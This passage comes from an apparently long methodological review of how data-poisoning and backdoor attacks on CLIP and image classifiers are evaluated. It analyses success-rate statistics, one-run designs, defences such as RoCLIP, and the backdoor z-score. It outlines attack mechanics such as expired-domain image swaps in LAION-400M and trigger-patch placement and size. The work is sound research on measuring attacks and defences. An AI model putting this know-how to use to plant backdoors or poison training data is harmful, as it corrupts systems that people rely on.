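where $f_{i,j}$ is model $i$ after epoch $j$, and $y_t$ is the true label of the target $x_t$. The idea is that an image whose label keeps changing during training lies close to a boundary between classes, so a few poisons can push it across. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 models and 40 epochs. The dominant prediction score replaces the true label with whichever label the models give most often, for cases where nobody knows the true one.

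The other two measures also take the wrong label $y_p$ into account. Poisoning distance starts from a clean model with weights $w$ and takes a single step that makes the wrong label more likely for the target. The distance is the smallest step that changes the label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w - \eta\,\nabla_w \ell(x_t, y_p; w)) = y_p\}$$

The last measure, $\tau$, is a theoretical lower bound on the poison rate needed to reach the weights this step produces. Once a clean model exists, computing $\delta$ takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds.

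EPA predicts attack success well at the extremes. For each class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, using all nine wrong labels and eight models per attack, for a total of 72,000 runs. Among planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA images.

The poison may not have caused some of the low-EPA successes, because a clean model often gets those images wrong. In a later comparison of labels, Xu and colleagues left out 1,135 of the 9,000 image-label pairs because the clean model already gave the attacker's label. Nearly all of these must involve low-EPA images, and they would make up about a quarter of the low-EPA pairs. However, they don't explain the gap. If planes are typical and every such pair counted as a success, the attack must still have worked on about 92% of the remaining low-EPA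 pairs.

EPA does much worse on randomly chosen targets. Across 200 random images from one class, its correlation with the success rate was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for another attack, Bullseye Polytope. Squaring these correlations shows that EPA accounts for 2% and 26% of the variation in success rates. The dominant prediction score had even weaker correlations, −0.095 and −0.390. With 200 images, a correlation of −0.095 is indistinguishable from zero, though Xu and colleagues take the consistent negative sign as confirmation that the score can stand in for EPA.

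The two findings are compatible. The experiment on extremes leaves out the 900 or so planes in between, where EPA is less informative. A poison rate of 1% is also high enough that most attacks succeed whatever the target. For dogs at that rate, the success rates were 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA images, but at 0.25% they were 59% and 95%. In another test with ten hard and ten easy images, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased success on the hard ones only from 64% to 73%. On the easy ones, success reached 70% at a rate of just 0.1%.

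Of the measures that take the label into account, $\delta$ and $\tau$ each correctly ordered the easiest and hardest wrong labels for eight of the ten classes.

### Stratified sampling of targets

To stratify by EPA, a researcher would sort the possible targets by EPA, split the list into, say, four equal groups, and draw eight targets from each. The average over the 32 runs would still estimate the success rate for random targets, but without the risk of drawing mostly easy images by chance.

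The gain is at most the share of variance that the measure explains. With $\rho = 0.5$ and the correlations above, 32 stratified runs would be worth about 37 ordinary ones for Bullseye Polytope, but only 32.4 for gradient matching, which is too small a gain to justify the effort. These figures assume a roughly linear relationship, and EPA may do better at low poison rates. The measure would also take too much compute for CLIP, since training a hundred clean models would take 10,000 GPU-hours, three times as much as repeating the 32-model experiment. Using the checkpoints of a single clean run would take less compute, but Xu and colleagues don't test this.

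The case for using strata to report results is stronger. Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators give the success rate on the hardest images, because an average over random targets doesn't show how often an attack fails on them. This is useful when judging an attack that is said to work on any target. For a developer, the worst case is the easiest images, because an attacker can corrupt those with the least effort. Reporting the hard and easy groups separately serves both purposes, as long as nobody presents either figure, or their unweighted mean, as the average for all images.

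### Comparing two methods on the same targets

To learn which of two attacks works better, or whether a defence helps, researchers can deal with differences between targets more cheaply by using a paired comparison, which tests both methods on the same targets.

Both of the main evaluations from 2020 compare attacks on the same set of targets. *Witches' Brew* reran the same ten combinations of target, label and images to be altered, with the same random seeds, for every method. It tuned its attack on one set of seeds and evaluated it on another. It also published the list of targets, but encouraged others to draw new ones so that the field wouldn't overfit to those ten. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same 100 random choices of target and images for every attack in their benchmark, to remove a source of variation from the comparison.

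Schwarzschild and colleagues found that earlier papers often tested a single pair of classes. In their own tests, two earlier attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time on random pairs, compared with 80% and 83% on the pairs the attacks' inventors had used. They say that success rates "change dramatically" under random sampling, but with 100 trials for each rate, only the gap between 92% and 80% is clearly larger than chance.

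To analyse paired results, we count how often exactly one of the two methods succeeds. Let $q$ be the share of pairs where this happens and $\Delta$ the difference between the success rates. The number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

If the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated, telling a 40% success rate from a 50% one would take 385 pairs, which is as many runs per attack as with separate targets. If the same images are hard for both methods and targets account for half the variance, the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.5. Then $q$, the probability that the two outcomes differ, falls from 0.50 to 0.255, and about 192 pairs are enough.

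Pairing can also change the conclusion drawn from data already collected. Suppose that, in 32 pairs, both attacks succeed 11 times, only the first succeeds twice, only the second succeeds 10 times, and both fail 9 times. The totals are 13 and 21 out of 32. Treating these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 8%. McNemar's test, which uses only the 12 pairs where the attacks disagree, gives 4%. Readers can't run this test from two overall percentages, so researchers who fix their targets should publish the outcome for each target.

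It is less clear how much sharing the *training seed* adds. Two runs with the same seed start from the same weights, but they diverge during training because their poisons differ. Neither 2020 study measures whether the luck of one run carries over to the other. Using the same seed does no harm, but only the shared targets can be relied on to reduce the noise.

### From small classifiers to CLIP

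Nobody has shown that targets account for half the variance in contrastive pretraining. Gradient matching alters images other than the target, while the attack on CLIP adds the target image itself to the training data with false captions. This more direct method could make CLIP targets more alike in difficulty. But success might depend on things that hardly matter for CIFAR-10, such as how many near-copies of the target are already in the dataset with correct captions.

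Chance differences between training runs could also have a larger effect on CLIP attacks. Gradient matching at 1% uses 500 poisons out of 50,000 images, while the headline CLIP attack used three out of 3 million image-text pairs. With so few poisons, the result may depend a good deal on when each one comes up in training and which other pairs share its batch.

The difficulty measures are even less certain to carry over. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the order reversed in three of four comparisons. The attack worked better on high-EPA images, in one case succeeding on 66% of them and 25% of low-EPA images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had too few images per class to learn well, and they leave large pretrained models to future work. CLIP's zero-shot classifier in the 32-model experiment had 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues also exclude backdoors, whose difficulty they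 expect to depend largely on the trigger.

Using a new random target in every run avoids most of these doubts. Measuring $\rho$ for CLIP with 8 targets and four runs each would take another 3,200 GPU-hours if each run had only one target. Poisoning several targets in each run would take far fewer and would also separate the run effect from the residual, if the attacks don't affect one another.

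## Many targets poisoned in one run: sixteen images in RoCLIP and twenty in LAION-400M

To test a defence called RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues planted attacks on sixteen target images in one training set, trained CLIP on it once to save compute, and counted how many of the sixteen got the attacker's label. Carlini and Terzis had also poisoned several images per model, but they repeated the training. Yang and colleagues did not, so all sixteen of their outcomes depend on the same initial weights and order of training data.

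### Fifteen of sixteen and two of sixteen

The training set was a million random pairs from Conceptual Captions. Yang and colleagues drew targets and labels as Carlini and Terzis did, and paired each target image with 50 captions about its wrong label. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 16 images (93.75%) without a defence and on 2 (12.5%) with RoCLIP. In every third epoch, RoCLIP trains each image on the most similar caption from a random pool, which separates most poisoned images from their false captions.

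If the sixteen outcomes were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals for the poisoning success rate would be 72% to 99% without the defence and 3.5% to 36% with it. These are far apart, so the experiment looks like strong evidence that RoCLIP reduces poisoning. It is much weaker evidence about how to tune the defence, because the drop from two successes to none when the pool was used in every second epoch could easily be due to chance.

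### Twenty images among 400 million pairs

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) put even more attacks into one run, at a much larger scale. They studied a weakness in datasets that consist of captions and links to images. Some of the linked web domains have expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later, but can't change the captions. To test whether controlling the images is enough, the researchers replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs. They then trained a model on that copy using OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP.

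The run contained attacks with two different goals, each on ten images:

- For the first goal, they chose ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple". For each class they found 1,000 captions containing the word on domains an attacker could buy, and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. The model gave the picture the chosen label for 60% of the targets.
- For the second goal, they chose ten harmless images and put each one in place of 1,000 images whose captions the dataset marks as unsafe. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to flag the harmless images, and it flagged 90% of them.

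The main text gives the second figure as "above 90%", while the appendix gives 90%. The appendix is probably right, because with ten images the only possible result above 90% is 100%. But the appendix misplaces a decimal point in the poison rate. The main text correctly gives the rate as 0.00025%, or one thousand pairs in 400 million.

Again assuming independence, the Wilson interval is 31% to 83% for six successes out of ten and 60% to 98% for nine out of ten. Even under that assumption, the data wouldn't show that the second goal is easier, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

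Carlini and colleagues say they had to run all the attacks in parallel because retraining CLIP is so expensive. Their model processed about 140 times as many image-caption pairs as one of the 32 Conceptual Captions models. Six of the attacks succeeded, which luck can't explain when there are 1,000 possible labels. The run therefore shows convincingly that targeted poisoning *can* work on a dataset of 400 million pairs, even when the attacker didn't write the captions.

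The run doesn't show how often the attack would work if someone trained the model again. If we count a run as successful when the attack works on most of its targets, one success in one run shows only that more than 5% of runs would succeed, with one-sided 95% confidence. The 60% also doesn't estimate the success rate for random labels, because the researchers needed classes whose names appear in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains.

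### What sixteen outcomes from one run are worth

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Patients in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, and *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* warns that standard methods then underestimate the uncertainty. In our case, the training run corresponds to the hospital. Some runs may be easier to poison than others for every target at once, and $\sigma_R^2$ from the previous section is the variance of this run effect.

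Let $v = \mu(1-\mu)$ be the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Two targets in the same run have the run effect in common, so if the attacks don't affect each other, the correlation between their outcomes is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

To get the variance of the average over $k$ targets in one run, we add up the $k$ variances and the $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho_R v$, and divide by $k^2$:

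$$\frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[kv + k(k-1)\rho_R v\bigr] = \frac{v}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho_R\bigr]$$

If the outcomes were independent, the variance would be $v/k$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing $k$ by it gives the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative. For sixteen targets and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 15 \times 0.1 = 2.5$, so there are $16/2.5 = 6.4$ effective observations.

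Nobody has measured $\rho_R$ for CLIP. The table shows how the RoCLIP result would change under several possible values. The intervals are approximate Wilson intervals, calculated with the effective number of observations in place of 16.

| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Effective observations | Undefended (15 of 16) | With RoCLIP (2 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 72% to 99% | 3.5% to 36% |
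| 0.05 | 1.75 | 9.1 | 62% to 99% | 2% to 45% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 55% to 99% | 2% to 51% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 38% to 100% | 1% to 67% |

For LAION-400M, a correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to 24–88% for the first goal and 47–99% for the second.

Each target added to a run provides less information than the one before. A single run can't be worth more than $1/\rho_R$ independent observations, which is ten if the correlation is 0.1. Adding runs has no such limit. At the same correlation, five runs with sixteen targets each would be worth 32 independent observations, as many as 32 runs with one target each, and would use less than a sixth of the compute.

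The comparison between RoCLIP and ordinary training uses one run of each. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticised a trial of a depression treatment that had a single group of patients in each condition, because such a trial cannot separate the effect of the treatment from a difference between the two groups. The same problem applies in principle to RoCLIP, since the defended run might have been hard to poison even without the defence.

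I doubt this explains a drop from 15 to 2. A gap this large would be significant at the 5% level unless the correlation within runs were about 0.3 or higher. Two training runs on the same data differ mainly in their random seeds, so they probably vary less than two hospitals, which can differ in their staff, their patients and much else. In the backdoor tests, RoCLIP also reduced the share of triggered images that the model got wrong from 78% to 0%. The defence very probably works, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

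### Why we need a second run to see the correlation

We can't estimate $\rho_R$ from a single run. Fifteen successes out of sixteen would be unsurprising if every attack independently had a 94% chance of succeeding. That result would be equally unsurprising if half of all runs were easy to poison, the other half were almost impossible to poison, and this happened to be an easy one. The variance among the sixteen outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because for yes-or-no outcomes it depends only on the number of successes.

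With two or more runs, we can check whether the success rates differ between runs by more than independent outcomes would. Suppose each run has $k$ new random targets. Let $\bar p$ be the average success rate over all runs and $s^2$ the sample variance of the rates of the individual runs. Then we can estimate the design effect $D$ and the correlation by

$$\hat D = \frac{k\,s^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}, \qquad \hat\rho_R = \frac{\hat D - 1}{k-1}$$

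If a second undefended run had nine successes out of sixteen, compared with fifteen in the first, the average success rate would be 75% and $s^2$ would be 0.0703. The estimated design effect would then be 6.0 and the estimated correlation 0.33. If outcomes were independent, two runs would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time.

Two runs are enough to detect a correlation that strong, but they would usually miss a weaker one. If the true correlation were 0.1, two runs with sixteen targets each would give a significant result only about one time in five, and reaching 80% power would take about 15 runs. Both figures apply to moderate success rates. When nearly every attack succeeds, the runs look alike even if some are easier to poison. Fifteen runs on a million pairs would take roughly 400 GPU-hours, estimated from the number of pairs a model processes.

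Another option is to put the *same* targets in every run. With eight targets in each of four runs, we could compare outcomes across targets to see how much the targets vary, and across runs to see how much the runs vary. On the full Conceptual Captions, measuring the share of variance between targets this way would take about 400 GPU-hours, an eighth of what it would take with one target per run. With only four runs, the estimate of the run effect would still be rough.

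### When the attacks affect one another

So far we have assumed that an attack is equally likely to succeed whether or not other attacks share its training set. If that is false, the attacks interfere with one another. More runs reduce the imprecision that correlation causes, but interference can leave the average wrong however many runs we do, because each run tests an attack alongside fifteen others and we want to know how often it succeeds alone.

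Interference could come about in at least three ways.

If two targets have the same wrong label, the captions for one may help or hinder the attack on the other. Sixteen labels drawn at random from 1,000 include a repeat about 11% of the time. Related labels are much more common, since ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog. In the LAION-400M run, all ten images for the second goal were paired with unsafe text, so 10,000 pairs linked such text with harmless pictures. This might have moved the embeddings of unsafe text towards harmless pictures in general, so that the filter would also have flagged some harmless images that were not targets. Carlini and colleagues give no figure for such images.

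Yang and colleagues give the poison rate of their main attack as 0.005%, or 50 pairs in a million. With sixteen targets, the training set had 800 poisoned pairs, or 0.08%. Their strongest attack used 10,000 captions per image, which they call a rate of 1%. If all sixteen targets were in the same run, there were 160,000 poisoned pairs, equal to about a sixth of the million-pair dataset. That many poisons could change how the model learns everything else. We can't check this from the published results, because the table that compares poison rates gives identical accuracy figures for four rates between 0.005% and 1%.

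The model has limited capacity to learn the false pairings while it also fits the true ones, so it may learn each false pairing less well when there are more of them.

In RoCLIP's undefended run, fifteen of the sixteen attacks succeeded, so interference between them can have caused at most one failure. We can't put a similar limit on how many attacks interference helped, since some of the fifteen successes might have failed on their own.

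A defence's performance may also depend on the total number of poisoned pairs. RoCLIP's pool has 20,000 captions, so on average it should hold about one of the 50 false captions for each target, and the other targets' captions should matter little unless the labels are related. The total is more likely to affect a defence that sorts the whole dataset into clean and suspicious pairs, because the experiment would test it against sixteen attacks at once, when a developer might face only one.

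Researchers who audit the privacy of machine-learning models have already run into interference. An auditor plants marked examples, called canaries, in the training set and tries to tell from the finished model which of them it was trained on. The traditional method uses many training runs. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one, in which the auditor includes a random subset of the canaries and counts how many guesses are correct. According to Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, canaries in the same run can make each other harder to detect, which weakens the audit. They design canaries that are easy to detect but disturb each other as little as possible, partly by pushing their embeddings towards right angles.

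A poisoning study could copy this by choosing images and labels that have little to do with each other. But the targets would no longer be a random sample, so the success rate would apply only to targets chosen that way. Randomizing which canaries are included seems easier to copy. For the safety filter, a researcher could pick twenty harmless images, poison a random ten of them, and see how many of the other ten the filter flags. Detecting interference itself would require comparing runs that contain different attacks, which a later experiment on a language model did formally.

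### Is the one-run figure "at least as high"?

Yang and colleagues say that with their method the success rate will be "at least as high" as in the 32-model experiment. The number they got is certainly higher, at 93.75% compared with 40% for three poisons. But the two experiments differ in several ways that have nothing to do with the number of runs:

| | 32-model experiment | RoCLIP, undefended |
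|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 1 million |
| Poisons per target | 3 for the 40% result | 50 |
| Poison rate per target | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Epochs | 30 | 24 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |

Each target had about seventeen times as many poisons, and the poisoning rate was fifty times as high. Yang and colleagues expect the smaller dataset to make the attack more successful. These differences are probably enough to explain the higher success rate, so the 93.75% is not a substitute for the 40%.

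The "at least as high" claim doesn't hold in general. If the attacks don't affect each other, counting images in one run estimates the same average as counting models over 32 runs, though a single run will sometimes fall above that average and sometimes below it. If the attacks do affect each other, the one-run figure could be too high or too low, depending on whether they help or hinder each other. Testing the claim would require the same dataset, recipe and poison count for both designs.

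### The same sixteen targets in later papers

Other papers adopted this practice. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), by the RoCLIP team, introduced another defence, SafeCLIP, and again reported the share of sixteen random target images that got the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of targets they used to test their defence, OTCCLIP, but every success rate they report for targeted poisoning is a multiple of one sixteenth. Neither paper mentions repeated runs. The 24-target experiment by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, seems to have the same design.

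Because both later papers also tested RoCLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, we can compare three results for one defence.

| Paper | Stated poison rate | Undefended | With RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, on RoCLIP | 0.005% | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Yang and colleagues, on SafeCLIP | 0.05% | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.05% in one place, 0.5% in another | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

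The difference between none and nine successes would be too large to be chance if the outcomes were independent. The higher poison rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment might explain it, if 0.5% is the correct figure. But in the original paper, RoCLIP still held the attack's success rate to 0% at that poison rate when it used the pool in every second epoch. A different training recipe or an unlucky run could also explain the difference. With one run per paper, we can't tell which.

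Two later papers also report 93.75% for the undefended model, but the three results may not be separate measurements. All three papers give exactly the same accuracy figures for that model on every test dataset they share, yet they describe training for 24, 48 and 32 epochs. Separately trained models would hardly match to the last digit, so at least some of the figures must come from the same model.

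Small differences between defences call for particular caution. The SafeCLIP paper emphasises that its method beats RoCLIP by 37.5 percentage points on Visual Genome, another dataset of captioned images. Poisoning succeeded on none of the targets against SafeCLIP and on six out of sixteen against RoCLIP. That difference is significant at the 5% level if the outcomes are independent, but a correlation of just 0.06 between outcomes in the same run would make it non-significant.

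A reported success rate of 0% also leaves room for a much higher true rate. Even if outcomes are independent, no successes in sixteen attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the limit rises to about 38%. Zhang and colleagues write that OTCCLIP reduces the success rate to 0% on all datasets, but their table shows 6.25% for one of them, or one image out of sixteen.

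The SafeCLIP paper also has an experiment with three backdoors in one training set, each with its own trigger and label. Carlini and Terzis had ruled out putting several backdoors in one run for their own experiments. Yang and colleagues report only the defended model, on which every backdoor had a success rate of 0%, so we can't tell whether the backdoors would have affected each other without the defense.

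Reporting counts as well as percentages would make such results easier to interpret. The RoCLIP paper gives the success rate against one alternative defence as 58.3% in a table and 53.84% in the text. Neither is a multiple of one sixteenth. They would fit seven out of twelve and seven out of thirteen, so some targets may be missing from the count, but the paper doesn't explain why. A second run of each model with sixteen new targets would help even more and, by the same scaling as before, would take somewhat under 30 GPU-hours per model on a million pairs.

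## Eight models and a continuous score: the backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis couldn't save compute by putting several backdoors in one run. After using about 10,000 GPU-hours on direct measurements, they trained eight models per setting instead of 32 and gave each model a continuous score, the backdoor z-score, rather than recording success or failure.

### What a yes-or-no outcome loses

Cancer trials often count a treatment as a success if a patient's tumours shrink by at least 30%. A patient whose tumours shrink by 29% then counts the same as one whose tumours don't shrink at all. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* points out that using a cut-off reduces statistical power and that researchers have to decide where to set it.

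We can calculate the loss in a simple case. Suppose every training run has an underlying score, the scores follow a normal curve, and the attack succeeds when the score passes a threshold. We want to know whether a small change to the attack shifts the curve. If we record only successes and failures, the number of runs we need goes up by a factor of

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\varphi(c)^2}$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $c$ is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The factor is 1.6 when the attack succeeds half the time, 2.9 at 90% and 4.5 at 95%.

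Eight scored runs therefore estimate the success rate about as precisely as 13 yes-or-no runs if that rate is 50%. They match 32 yes-or-no runs only if the rate is around 94% (or 6%). Cutting the runs to a quarter makes sense for attacks that nearly always work or nearly always fail, but it loses precision in between. The loss is greatest if the runs fall into two clusters, clear successes and clear failures, because the score then adds almost nothing to the yes-or-no result and eight scored runs are only about as precise as eight yes-or-no runs.

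*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested the same idea on real data by reanalysing comparisons of robot control policies, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. The comparisons tended to need fewer trials to reach a decision with partial credit than with yes-or-no results from the same evaluations, and the scoring took evaluators essentially no extra work.

A continuous score is better than a yes-or-no score only if it differs between settings by more than it varies between runs of the same setting. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) therefore compares the two kinds of score for language models by their signal-to-noise ratio across training seeds. The score also has to measure what a developer cares about, which is usually whether the model gives the wrong label.

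### From pairs of images to a score

The z-score uses only the image encoder $f$ and the trigger. To calculate it for one trained model, a researcher would:

1. Take pairs of ordinary images and compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Call the mean $\mu_0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_0$.
2. Put the trigger on both images in each pair and compute the similarities again. Call the new mean $\mu_1$.
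3. Divide the increase by the spread among the ordinary pairs:

$$z = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

If the backdoor has worked, the encoder should place all triggered images close together, whatever else they show. Carlini and Terzis plot an example in which 0.01% of the dataset was poisoned. Pairs of ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1 and pairs of triggered images had 0.78, a difference they describe as five standard deviations.

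The printed formula divides by the variance, $\sigma_0^2$, but this must be a mistake. A gap of 0.68 equals five standard deviations, so $\sigma_0 = 0.136$ and the variance is 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the highest score in the paper is 5.9.

The mistake has carried over into later work. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) adapted the score to backdoors in CLIP's text encoder and kept the variance, so its scores are on a different scale and depend on the units. If we wrote the similarities above as percentages, 78 and 10, the variance version would fall from 37 to 0.37, while the standard-deviation version would stay at 5.

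The z-score has a maximum because a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. For the model in the example, the maximum is $(1 - 0.1)/0.136 \approx 6.6$, so a score of 5 is about three quarters of the maximum.

### Where to put the trigger, and how large to make it

Carlini and Terzis used the score to study where an attacker should put the patch. They tested five poison counts, from 75 to 1,500 images among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions. For each count they tested two placements, with the patch either in the upper left corner of every poisoned image or at a random position. Training eight models per setting took 80 runs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours, whereas training 32 would have taken 320 runs and 32,000 GPU-hours.

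They expected the fixed position to work better, since a patch that is always in the same place should be easier to learn. It did work better when there were few poisoned images. At 75 poisoned images, the fixed patch gave a z-score of 2.5 when the patch was also in the corner of the test images, and a lower score when it was elsewhere. Random placement gave a score of almost zero.

Always placing the patch in the corner worked better up to around 300 poisoned images, after which varying its position worked better. Adding more poisons helped only slightly when the patch stayed in the corner, but helped a great deal when its position varied. A model trained on randomly placed patches also responded equally well wherever the patch appeared in a test image. An experiment at a single poison count would not have shown the reversal, and either placement could have looked better depending on the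 count chosen.

They describe random placement as becoming "orders of magnitude more effective". The z-score could rise from 2.5 to 6.6 at most, so the phrase can't refer to that. They may have meant the probability that two images share a label, which rises exponentially with the images' similarity, but they give no figures for it.

To test trigger size, they poisoned 75 images and again trained eight models per size. On images of 224 × 224 pixels, a 2 × 2 patch didn't work. The attack began to work at 4 × 4, which is 0.03% of the image, and was significantly stronger at 16 × 16, or 0.5%. Larger patches brought no significant improvement, and the score may have fallen at 32 × 32.

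For models of the main size, the z-score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. If that range comes from eight runs, the standard deviation is about 0.3, and a 95% interval for the mean of the eight extends about 0.25 on either side. Eight runs per setting would then be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.45 between two settings with 80% power. The runs may vary more at 75 poisons, where the attack is only partly effective.

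The plots for these experiments are easy to misread because their captions label the plotted quantity "attack success rate". The result for patch size, for example, means that the encoder placed the triggered images closer together at 16 × 16 than at 4 × 4, not that the attack fooled the classifier more often.

### Close together, but under which label?

Carlini and Terzis justify the wording by saying that the z-score "directly measures attack success rate" with much lower variance. Their evidence is a plot of pairs of ordinary ImageNet images, in which the probability that two images share a label rises exponentially with their similarity.

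It is unclear which kind of label is meant, because the caption describes two images with the same *true* label, while the text describes two images that the model *classifies* the same way. Only the model's classification could tell us anything about a backdoor, since adding patches to images of a dog and a truck doesn't change their true labels, however similar their embeddings are.

Even on the second reading, the argument has two gaps. The relationship comes from ordinary pairs and may not hold for triggered ones. More importantly, two images can get the same label without getting the *attacker's* label.

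A simplified model shows what the score leaves out. Suppose the trigger adds the same component, a vector $c$ of length 1, to every embedding:

$$f(x \oplus b) = \sqrt{1-a}\;u_x + \sqrt{a}\;c$$

Here $x \oplus b$ is image $x$ with trigger $b$, $u_x$ is the part that depends on the image, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the common component. If $c$ is at right angles to every $u_x$, and the $u_x$ are as similar to each other as ordinary images, then the similarity of a triggered pair is $\mu_1 = a + (1-a)\mu_0$. A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to $a = 0.76$. The z-score therefore depends on the size of the common component but not on the direction of $c$, which largely determines the label. The attack works if $c$ points towards the attacker's caption and fails every time if $c$ points towards some other caption, such as "crossword puzzle", but the z-score is the same in both cases.

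The average can also hide differences between images. A z-score of 2.5 corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.44. The trigger could produce that mean by moving every image part of the way, and the success rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%. It could also produce the same mean by sending 61% of the images to a single point and having no effect on the rest, in which case the success rate could be 61%.

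The score does measure something the model learned from the poisons. It was close to zero after training on 75 randomly placed patches, so sharing a patch isn't enough to make two images' embeddings similar. Every poisoned image had a caption about the attacker's label, so images with the patch most likely end up near that label. I expect the score and the success rate to rise together over much of the range, but that doesn't mean one can be calculated from the other.

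Struppek and colleagues measured the z-score and also the average similarity between triggered prompts and the attacker's target prompt. When they trained on more poisoned prompts, the z-score rose (until about 3,200 prompts), but the similarity didn't change noticeably. A researcher with only the z-score would have concluded that the extra poisons brought the attacker closer to the goal. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to poisoned pretraining, because Struppek and colleagues modified a finished text encoder instead of pretraining one.

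Distance between embeddings can also help detect backdoored data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that backdoored training images have much sparser neighbourhoods in embedding space than clean ones. Standard outlier detectors can use this to screen a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions within 15 minutes on four GPUs. But Huang and colleagues judge whether an attack has worked by checking whether the zero-shot classifier gives a triggered image the attacker's label.

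### One encoder, several success rates

An image encoder has one z-score for a given trigger and set of test images, but the backdoor's success rate depends on how the encoder is used. The original backdoor experiments found different success rates for zero-shot classification and the linear probe, so no single score can match the success rate for every use.

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) examined this more systematically in *Beyond Native Success*. They reproduced five published CLIP backdoors, froze each poisoned model and changed only the way a downstream system used it, which they call the deployment interface. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, and the attacker's label was "airplane". The table gives success rates for three of the attacks.

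| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen image features | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor from the 32-model study | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Poisoned captions (ToxicTextCLIP) | 9.7% | not applicable | 0.09% |
| Trigger combined with a special prompt | 9.7% | 100% | 0.1% |

The figures near 10% mean the attack had no effect. A clean model also gives about 10%, presumably because a tenth of the test images really are airplanes.

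For the patch backdoor, the first two columns agree, unlike in the original experiments. That doesn't show whether the two classifiers agree in general, because they can't differ on an attack that always works. The reproduction also started from OpenAI's trained weights and had only ten classes, so its attack may have been easier than poisoning a model from scratch.

The third column is harder to interpret. The attack succeeds every time in zero-shot classification and almost never in retrieval, which is odd because zero-shot classification is itself a kind of retrieval, in which the model finds the closest of ten captions to an image. Xiang and colleagues explain that the backdoor is in the image encoder and doesn't carry over to searches that start from text. However, their description of the retrieval test fits several metrics, and random ranking would also give 0.01% if one item in 10,000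 counted as a success, so the result may depend heavily on what they counted as one.

They tested the explanation by swapping encoders between models. A poisoned image encoder paired with a clean text encoder gave the attacker's label 99.99% of the time, while a clean image encoder paired with a poisoned text encoder gave it 9.94% of the time. The backdoor's effect therefore comes mainly from the image encoder, so the z-score, which uses only image embeddings, is a suitable measure for this attack.

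The backdoor z-score would miss a backdoor in the text encoder. Xiang and colleagues built one, called BadTextTower, by modifying the weights directly. Adding a trigger word to the text for "automobile" made the model choose that text for 99.1% of airplane images. When a system used only the image encoder, the attack succeeded 0.17% of the time.

They also mark a result as "not applicable" and exclude it from averages when the trigger can't enter an interface or the attacker's goal has no meaning there. For example, a text trigger can't enter a system that takes only images. Recording a zero would make the attack look weaker, or the model safer, than the evidence supports.

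### Turning the score into a usable proxy

To use the z-score as a proxy for the success rate, researchers would first have to measure both on the same models and work out how one predicts the other. Carlini and Terzis could have done this with the 96 models they had used to measure the success rate directly at three poison counts. Calculating the z-scores would have required no further training, but they don't report this comparison.

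The calibration has to cover the middle of the range of success rates. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports a success rate of 99.94% for a model trained on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned images. Testing a score on models like that and on clean ones can show that it separates the extremes, but not what an intermediate score means. Scores designed for detection have the same limitation. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) looks for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. The average loss during reconstruction was 5.2 for a clean model, and −8.2 and −11.2 for two backdoored models whose reconstructed triggers worked 95% and 99% of the time. That gap is large enough to flag a backdoor, but we can't use it to tell how well a trigger with a loss of 0 would work.

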